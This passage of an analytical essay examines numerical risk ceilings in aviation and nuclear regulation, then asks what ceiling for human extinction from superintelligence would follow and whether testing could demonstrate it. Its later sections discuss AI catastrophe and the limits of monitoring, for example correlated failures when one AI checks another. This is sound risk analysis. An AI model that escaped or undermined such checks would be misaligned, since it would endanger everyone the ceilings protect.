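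The British upper limit is about 200 times the American objective for prompt deaths. The British regulator will not normally tolerate a risk above its limit at any plant, while the American objective is an aspiration for the industry as a whole, so the ratio does not mean that British reactors are 200 times more dangerous. Comparing two ceilings requires knowing what happens to a plant that is above or below them.

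### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. From the accident record, the regulators estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight-hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, with the rest due to other causes such as pilot error. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all the systems together to cause at most one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours.

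To check a design against that budget, somebody would have had to add up every dangerous failure on the airplane, which the regulators considered impractical. They assumed instead that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is an outcome, such as the loss of all flight controls, that one or more faults could produce. Each received an equal share of the budget:

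1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour.

In *AMJ 25.1309*, the European counterpart of the FAA's guidance, the regulators acknowledge that they assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single failure condition, though people often take it for the chance that an airliner crashes. If an airliner had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, system failures alone would cause one accident per 10 million hours, and pilot error, weather and other causes would add to that. In recent years the world's airlines have had about one fatal accident for every several million flights, or very roughly one per 10 million hours. That rate is about 100 times the limit for a single condition but does not contradict it. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

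Airliner safety depends on most failure conditions being much rarer than the rule requires. The airplanes of one type might fly 50 million hours in total before the last is retired. In that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 5% chance of ever occurring, but 100 such conditions would cause about five crashes.

Less severe failures have looser limits. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, is allowed about once in 10 million hours, and a "major" one about once in 100,000. Whoever classifies a failure therefore decides how much safety the manufacturer has to show.

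The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because airliners designed under them have been acceptably safe in service. That record justifies the numbers better than the original derivation did, but only for similar aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to some electric air taxis. These aircraft have no long accident record, and there is little reason to think they have the 100 catastrophic failure conditions assumed in the original derivation.

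### Fault trees and shared causes

To show that a design meets its limit, engineers often use a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works down to the faults that could produce it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all occur, provided those failures are independent, and add the probabilities when any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

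This example uses a simplified reactor and invented numbers. The reactor's core stays hot after shutdown and needs a steady flow of water, which electric pumps supply. If the grid fails, two diesel generators can power the pumps. If both generators fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can take over.

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| The grid fails | 1 in 20 per year |
| Generator A fails when needed | 1 in 50 |
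| Generator B fails when needed | 1 in 50 |
| The steam-driven pump fails when needed | 1 in 20 |
| All four fail together, if independent | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |

None of these parts is especially reliable, and the operator could estimate a failure rate of 1 in 50 from a few hundred test starts. Redundancy lets engineers use such rates to calculate a probability far too small to measure.

Suppose that once in 5,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both generators and the steam-driven pump. The engineer adds this as a separate branch, and the total becomes 1/1,000,000 + 1/5,000, or about 1 in 5,000 per year. The risk is now about 200 times as high, and twice the NRC's benchmark for core damage. A third generator in the same basement would hardly help, because the flood would disable it too.

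Shared causes raise the risk even when they account for only some failures. If one in ten of each generator's failures came from something that stopped both generators, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both would rise from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 430. Identical copies of a computer program are an extreme case, because every copy has the same bugs.

Something close to the flood example happened in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and the diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of them and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. A similar accident happened in aviation in 1989, when the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. More than 100 people died in the crash landing.

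The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for reasons failures might not be independent. They check which parts sit close together, which ones a bird strike or burst tyre could hit at once, and whether the same design or maintenance mistake could affect every copy of a part. This search depends on what engineers think to look for, and no formula can show that it is complete.

Hidden failures, such as a flat spare tyre, can also make the calculation wrong. Suppose a backup breaks about once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours. The chance that it is already broken when the main system fails is then at most 1 in 1,000. If the main system fails once in a million hours, the pair just meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours. If mechanics check the backup only every 1,000 hours, the same design can reach ten times the limit.

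### The calculations against the record

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years and had three famous core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 7,000 reactor-years, or one melted reactor per 4,000, since three reactors melted at Fukushima. Both rates are worse than the NRC's benchmark of one per 10,000 reactor-years, but there have been too few accidents to prove much. If every reactor had exactly met the benchmark, we would expect about two accidents by now, with roughly a one in three chance of three or more.

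The list also omits partial meltdowns at several smaller or experimental power reactors. One occurred in 1966 at the Lake Erie reactor whose construction permit the Supreme Court had upheld in 1961. Part of the fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow. The metal came from plates that the designers had added late, as a safety measure. No significant radiation reached the public.

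The record is harder to reconcile with operators' calculations for their own plants, which often put the risk at around 1 in 50,000 or lower. If that had been the true world average, the chance of three or more accidents so far would be under 1%. Part of the explanation is that those assessments never covered Chernobyl's flawed Soviet design, but many early ones also left out floods and earthquakes. Operators have learned a lot since 1979, so the historical rate probably overstates today's risk, though nobody can say by how much.

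The calculations can also be inconsistent. In an older report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The owner's assessments originally rated an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. The method may still be good at finding a plant's weak points, and the NRC values it for that, but it is a poor way to tell whether a plant is just above or just below the risk ceiling.

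Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX went wrong when it classified the hazard, before any probabilities were calculated. The airplane's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The permitted probability of a major failure is 10,000 times higher than that of a catastrophic one, and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply. Boeing later gave the software much more control over the tail without fully revising the assessment it had sent to the FAA.

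In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off the software on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The crews faced several alarms at once while the software kept pushing the nose down. Neither crew regained control, and the crashes killed 346 people. Fewer than 400 of the airplanes had entered service, all within the previous two years, so the fleet could have flown at most a few million hours. Two crashes in that many hours is a rate hundreds of times above the limit for a catastrophic failure.

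The FAA's method made this mistake easier to make. The agency assigns no probability to crew error, so it lets manufacturers treat the crew's response as certain once they judge that the crew can recognise the warning and manage the workload. Its 2024 guidance, which implements an instruction Congress gave after the crashes, asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise the warning and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all.

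### What makes a ceiling workable

Checking a system against a numerical risk ceiling requires parts whose failure rates can be measured separately and a design that shows how those parts combine. Without both, an estimate of one in a billion is only an opinion. Any risk assessment of a trained neural network has to overcome this difficulty.

Showing that a risk ceiling is met also requires long operating experience, which supplies failure rates and reveals accidents missing from the fault trees. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a serious mistake in the assumptions soon shows up. Nuclear power has much less experience to draw on. After 20,000 reactor-years, the record is still too short to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year from one of 1 in 5,000, and a new type of reactor starts with no record of its own.

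Someone other than the developer has to check the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and the 737 MAX shows how much can depend on one favourable classification. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

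Congress created the NRC in 1974 partly because its predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But a regulator can lose its independence. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reports that President Trump has removed a former NRC chairman. In 2025 he also ordered a wholesale review of the agency's rules.

Finally, people have to survive the failures and be able to respond to them. After Three Mile Island, American operators changed their staff training and control room layouts. After Fukushima, many plants bought portable pumps and generators and stored them away from the reactors. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash. Regulators could accept an arbitrary assumption about 100 failure conditions because, if it had been badly wrong, they would have seen it in the accident record and could have tightened the limit.

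## What ceiling would follow for human extinction

Stuart Russell has made the best-known attempt to apply nuclear regulators' reasoning to human extinction. If people accept a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, he argues, they should accept a chance of extinction no higher than 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, compares this with the 25% chance of catastrophe estimated by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the 10% estimated by Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concludes that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

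Russell puts the burden of proof on the developer. Koch writes in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants a company to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a fixed threshold. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell adds that the company must also show a benefit to people. Extinction is easier to define than "safe", but a ceiling on extinction risk alone would not limit the risk of a disaster that killed a billion people. Russell seems aware of this, since he told NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

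Russell's derivation is weaker than his conclusion. It starts from a meltdown limit of 1 in 10 million, which is a thousand times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In Koch's account, Russell uses 1 in a million, which is still a hundred times stricter. If Russell had applied the same steps to the American benchmark, his ceiling for extinction would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

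On the other hand, he makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. United Nations agencies have estimated that Chernobyl, the worst meltdown so far, may eventually kill about 4,000 people, and extinction would kill about two million times as many. The two problems have opposite effects on the limit, so his range could be reasonable even though the argument for it isn't.

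Russell's comparison also mixes a limit for one machine with a limit for the world. The world has more than 400 power reactors, and if each had a 1 in 10 million chance of melting down each year, the annual chance of a meltdown somewhere would be about 1 in 25,000. A ceiling on extinction risk has to cover every superintelligence together, so ten developers would have to share it.

### Compton's limit before the Trinity test

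At least one person with the power to stop a project is on record as having set a ceiling on the risk of extinction. In 1942, when a few physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe then did the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview reprinted in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Emil Konopinski and colleagues later worked it out in more detail.

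Compton's reported limit comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to him. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Buck's account that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* takes the same figure from Buck's article, so the reported limit was 3 in a million, not 3 in 100,000. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which looks like a slip.

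It is less clear whether Compton used such a limit. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" him and that ignition was impossible. Compton lived for three years after the article and apparently never corrected it. The physicist Adrian Kent checked Konopinski's analysis and found no probability in it, nor anything from which to calculate one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about this, and Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". Kent (2003) infers in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Compton did give the figure, and that he regarded a risk of about that size as the most he could accept.

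Compton's 1956 memoir sets a stricter standard, without a number in the passage that LaForge's *Trinity Bomb Test* quotes via the philosopher Toby Ord. Compton wrote that nobody must ever build the bomb without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that it could not explode the air or the sea. This is closer to a demand for proof than to a risk ceiling. It also fits better with what the physicists did, which was to argue from known physics that the reaction could not sustain itself. Even so, Konopinski and colleagues noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way.

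Compton was weighing the risk against the possibility that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test of July 1945, but the test went ahead while the war against Japan continued. A few scientists and officials made the decision in secret. Given the world population at the time, a 3 in a million chance of human extinction meant an expected 7,000 deaths.

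Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when newspapers asked whether a new collider on Long Island could create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the earth into more of themselves. One group of physicists derived an upper bound of 1 in 50 million on the risk of catastrophe over the machine's ten-year life, called this "safe and stringent", and added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent points out that their bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the planet over that period. Another group said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin, but withdrew the remark after he complained. Kent does not dispute that the collider was safe on theoretical grounds, but he objects that nobody had agreed on an acceptable limit beforehand and that people with a stake in the experiment were choosing one as they went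 along.

### Two conversions

The simplest way to compare a ceiling on the annual probability of extinction with ordinary risks is to multiply it by the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion. This gives the expected number of deaths per year, which is an average over many possible worlds. An extinction event kills everyone in a very few of those worlds and doesn't happen in the rest.

| Ceiling per year | Expected deaths per year |
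|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008, or one every 120 years or so |

By this measure Russell's range is not extreme. Airline crashes often kill a few hundred people a year, and few people think society should give up flying because of them. Kent used the same arithmetic to argue for stricter limits. The collider physicists' bound of 1 in 50 million allowed an expected 120 deaths, and he doubts that any government would have approved the machine if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. The comparison applies less well to AI, because a superintelligence might offer the public far more than a collider, but it shows that a risk of 1 in 50 million sounds safer than it is.

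The second conversion starts from a British rule about accidents that kill many people at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Suppose the permitted chance falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, so that an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. For 8.2 billion deaths, the limit is:

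1/5,000 × 50/8,200,000,000 = 1/820,000,000,000 per year,

or roughly 1 in a trillion. This is about 800 to 8,000 times stricter than Russell's range.

The ceiling depends heavily on how one extends the rule. The executive wrote it for a single industrial site in a country of fewer than 70 million people. One could argue that a technology serving the whole world should be allowed about 120 times as much risk, which would put the ceiling at about 1 in 7 billion. One could also argue, as the NRC's advisers did in 1980, that large accidents deserve extra weight. If the permitted chance fell with the square of the number of deaths, the ceiling would be about 1 in 100 quintillion. The executive did not design the rule for an accident more than a hundred million times as deadly as the one it mentions, so a precise answer would mean little.

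A third approach is to limit the risk to each person rather than the total. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. The American objective for people living near a reactor, 5 in 10 million per year, could therefore serve as the ceiling. That is 50 times the upper end of Russell's range, but an estimated risk of 5% is still 100,000 times higher.

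### Future people, consent and repeated risk

Expected deaths include only people alive now. Kent derives a limit of about 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year from established policy on radiation hazards, without giving any value to later generations. If future lives count as much as present ones, and the population stays at 10 billion until the sun consumes the earth, his limit falls to 10⁻²². People disagree about whether failing to be born is a loss, and the answer changes the ceiling by a factor of ten million. Regulators have not had to settle this question, because no reactor accident would cause human extinction.

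The conversions also don't account for whether people agreed to the risk. AI Impacts notes that 3 in a million is close to the chance of dying on a skydive, but skydivers choose to jump. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question "How safe is safe enough?" to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who argued that the answer depends on public values. Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Later researchers have questioned the size of this difference, but the difference is real. It counts against basing a ceiling on voluntary activities, because nobody can opt out of a superintelligence.

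A limit per year or per hour makes sense for reactors and airplanes because they pose a roughly steady danger. Much of the danger from superintelligence may come at once, soon after somebody builds it. An annual ceiling of 1 in 100 million adds up to about 1 in a million over a century, but it leaves unclear whether a developer may impose the whole century's risk in the first week. A limit on the decision to build, like Compton's limit on a single test, would fit that danger better. If some risk remained for as long as the system ran, it would need an annual limit as well.

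Russell's claim that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous shows how easy it is to confuse a one-time risk with an annual one. A one-time risk of 10% exceeds his ceiling by a factor of 10 million to 100 million. His smaller ratio fits a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 10% spread evenly over a century.

### The case for accepting more risk

All of these ceilings come from technologies with modest benefits. Other power plants can replace a nuclear plant, so the public loses little under a strict limit. In a talk summarised by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls AI "fundamentally different from nuclear technology" because its possible benefits are so large. If a superintelligence could end poverty and most disease, a ceiling that kept it from being built would also cause deaths.

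Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk would be worth taking. In his first model, AI raises consumption per person at a rate g each year and has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. Consumption grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). A planner who wants the highest expected welfare should keep going until

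v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from consuming slightly more. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% annual chance of extinction, and that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption, while the expected loss from extinction is 1% of six times consumption, or 6%, so it is worth starting. If the annual chance of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and the planner should never start. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up", but the example shows how a small change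 in the estimated risk can reverse the decision.

When to stop depends on how quickly people come to value extra consumption less as they get richer, which Jones calls γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer, and accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total extinction risk of 4%. Economists often use values above 1, partly because lower ones have consequences that few people would accept.

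Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption, which is closer to the decision whether to build a superintelligence. The highest tolerable risk is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI).

He calculates it for AI that raises annual growth from 2% to 10% and for AI that immediately makes consumption unlimited. He repeats both calculations assuming that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

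| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, the wellbeing that consumption can provide has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer life has no such limit. Jones discounts future welfare by 2% a year, half of which reflects the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes future wellbeing worth a third more. That alone justifies a risk of up to 25%, before counting any gain in consumption.

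Even the lowest figure in the table, 1.9%, is about two million times the upper end of Russell's range. Jones is not alone in tolerating risks of that size. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has put his own limit at perhaps as much as 2%, according to AI Impacts, if the reward were answers to humanity's greatest questions.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about extinction, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will die eventually unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance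 that it kills everyone, launching it increases expected lifespan when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would still be 33%.

Few people want to choose between building superintelligence now and never building it, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But if people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die during that year. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it is about nine years. If research halves the risk every year, the best time to build is when the risk has fallen to between 3% and 4%. Waiting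 for a risk of 1 in 100 million would be best in this model only if safety research were almost unimaginably fast.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have a system ready to deploy, then pause for some months or a few years to study it. They should also use test results to decide when to launch. The tests in his model can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

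His argument can also be made in terms of extinction alone. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity, and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. Each year of delay then carries an extinction risk 100,000 times the maximum Russell's ceiling allows for AI. If safety research reduces the AI risk by a tenth each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once that risk falls to 1%. This version appeals even to someone who cares mainly about future generations, but it requires an estimate of the other dangers, which is as hard to defend as any estimate of the AI risk.

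### If a rival would build it anyway

A developer can accept Russell's ceiling in principle and still refuse to follow it alone. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell believes the head of every main AI company wants to disarm. In his view, none can do so alone, because rivals would take the company's place and investors would remove any head who stopped.

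Suppose a careful company estimates a 10% chance of extinction if it builds a superintelligence, and 20% if a careless rival does. Building first reduces the danger if it stops the rival and the rival would otherwise have been more than 50% likely to succeed. In that case, a ceiling that applied only to the careful company would make extinction more likely. Compton and Oppenheimer reasoned much the same way about Germany, and people who fear a Chinese or American lead make the same argument today.

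The calculation changes if the first superintelligence does not stop the second. If both systems run and their risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Stopping the rival might require the careful company to take control of other countries' computers, which those countries could treat as an act of war. Every competitor can also regard itself as the careful one. If they all speed up for that reason, each has less time for precautions and the 10% rises. Competitors may also overestimate how close their rivals are. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, but Germany turned out to have been nowhere near building one.

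The argument is therefore a good objection to a ceiling on a single company but a poor one to a ceiling on all of them. It also means that the standard has to include enforcement, because a government that sets a limit must find some way to hold foreign developers to it. This is why Russell wants governments to act.

### Replies to Jones and Bostrom

Both models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people would not, because humanity survives in the second case, and that their view could lead to stricter limits.

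Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and warns that other considerations matter for the best overall date. He argued in 2003 that, for the sake of future generations, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Similarly, in Jones's model, if AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the tolerable risk falls towards zero as the planner cares more about the distant future. But if AI lengthens lives, caring more about the future can raise the tolerable risk above 90%, because all later generations live longer too. That figure depends on lower death rates making the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example without such growth, Jones gets a maximum of 50%.

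The surgery analogy fails on consent, because a heart patient hears the odds and decides for himself, while launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, healthy and contented ones. A 75-year-old with heart disease might sensibly accept a risk that would be terrible for a child. Somebody has to choose for both, and in practice it may be a company that expects to profit from the launch.

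A more practical reply is that the medical benefits may not require superintelligence. In Jones's figures, longer life accounts for most of the tolerable risk when γ is 2 or 3. If narrower AI tools and ordinary research halved the death rate anyway, and his other numbers were unchanged, even a superintelligence that brought unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only about 6% if γ is 2 and 2% if γ is 3. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing, or even a reliable prospect of one, could make it better to wait decades. Experts' estimates of the risk mostly range from about 5% to 25%, so in Jones's model the decision may depend on how much medicine can achieve without superintelligence.

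Jones also acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety research lowers the risk, but his main calculations omit this option. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added it to the model. In August 2025, the correction of a coding error showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases that the original results had missed.

Even if a risk of a few per cent were tolerated, a developer would still have to reduce it. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in a million saves an expected 8,200 lives among people now alive. At £2 million a life, that is worth about £16 billion. Under the British duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, a developer would have to spend more than that if necessary, unless the cost was grossly out of proportion to the benefit. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a follow-up paper by Jones on how much to spend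 on reducing the risk.

### What the public would accept

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for superintelligence's benefits. Pollsters have asked about worry and regulation instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that two-thirds of US adults thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Including that condition probably encourages agreement, and we can't infer from the result whether people would accept a 1% risk with good safeguards.

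Events in September 2026 suggest that many people had not knowingly accepted the risks researchers discuss. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views. Axios described an online panic as people discovered that experts routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. Views are a poor measure of opinion, but the reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had already made Bostrom's bargain.

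A proper survey would be difficult to design. Most people have little sense of the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, and their answers might change if the question mentioned curing cancer or their grandchildren. The designers would also have to specify whether the risk was annual or taken once. Even a clear result would only partly settle what risk is acceptable, because a risk of extinction that Americans voted to accept would fall equally on everyone who had no vote.

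## Whether testing can show that a catastrophe is rare enough

If a government set a risk ceiling, a developer would have to show that its system's risk was below that ceiling. The obvious way is to run the system many times and count the failures. If the risk were anywhere near the ceilings proposed for superintelligence, the developer would almost certainly see no failures, so it needs to know how much a test without failures can prove.

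### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any p that would have made the clean record very unlikely. By convention "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the largest p that the tester cannot rule out satisfies

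(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials cannot show it. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 trials only about one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this system's failure rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the trials.

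The same rule gives the length of clean record that a developer needs for any claim:

| Claimed maximum failure rate | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 per run | 300 runs |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million per year | 300 million years |

The second row is the American benchmark for core damage. Even if the world's reactors had run for their roughly 20,000 reactor-years without any core damage, that would not have been enough to show at 95% confidence that they meet this benchmark. The last row is the upper end of Stuart Russell's range for human extinction.

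Testers can save time by running many copies at once. A thousand airplanes flying around the clock would collect 3 billion hours in about 340 years. This helps less with superintelligence, because the ceiling applies to the combined risk from all copies in use. If a million copies will be in use, the risk from each has to be a million times lower than the ceiling, and testing a million copies at once would still take 300 million years. To finish much sooner, the developer would have to test far more copies than anyone planned to use.

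A limit on the risk per decision would have to be far stricter than 1 in 100 million. A developer could support a claim of that rate with 300 million tests without a catastrophic failure, but if AI systems made a billion decisions a day, the rate would allow ten catastrophes a day. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 100 million per year would take around 10²⁰ clean tests. A limit on the risk of the decision to build is even harder to test, because each trial is the launch of a superintelligence. Showing by trial that this risk is below 1 in a million would take 3 million launches without a catastrophe.

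### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers met this problem when computers took over the controls of airliners. Two papers from 1993 concluded that no kind of testing could show that software meets limits like aviation's. They were Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli.

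Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 1 in a billion. One copy of a system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a failure. Faster testing helps only if the system handles few inputs in normal use. If a program handled one input a month and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, the first failure would take an average of 16 days. But a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

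Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing enough. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a military-style command and control system in which total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs to the level aviation needs, and found that catching the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run.

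Redundancy also helps less with software than with hardware, where engineers can use it to build a very reliable reactor from mediocre pumps. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. A tester can also miss a correlation that is strong enough to make the estimate badly wrong. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would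 probably show no joint failure, and a tester who then assumed independence might put the risk hundreds of times too low. Developers who use one AI model to check another should expect a similar problem, especially if the two models share much of their training data.

Some complex software has turned out to be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers may achieve such reliability, but that nobody can know they have until the product has been in use for a very long time. Waiting that long to find out is tolerable for telephones, but not for a system whose failure could be catastrophic.

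Aviation authorities rely on development assurance for software and set no numerical limit for its errors. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidance barred assessors from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. The British approach better reflects what testing can show, but for a superintelligence the separate protection would have to hold against a system that outperforms the people who designed it.

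The general conclusion has lasted. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, notes that the main international standard for safety software highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, but this only made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the automatic pass-or-fail check is right. They also denied having set any universal limit, because how much a test can show depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

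### What prior evidence can add

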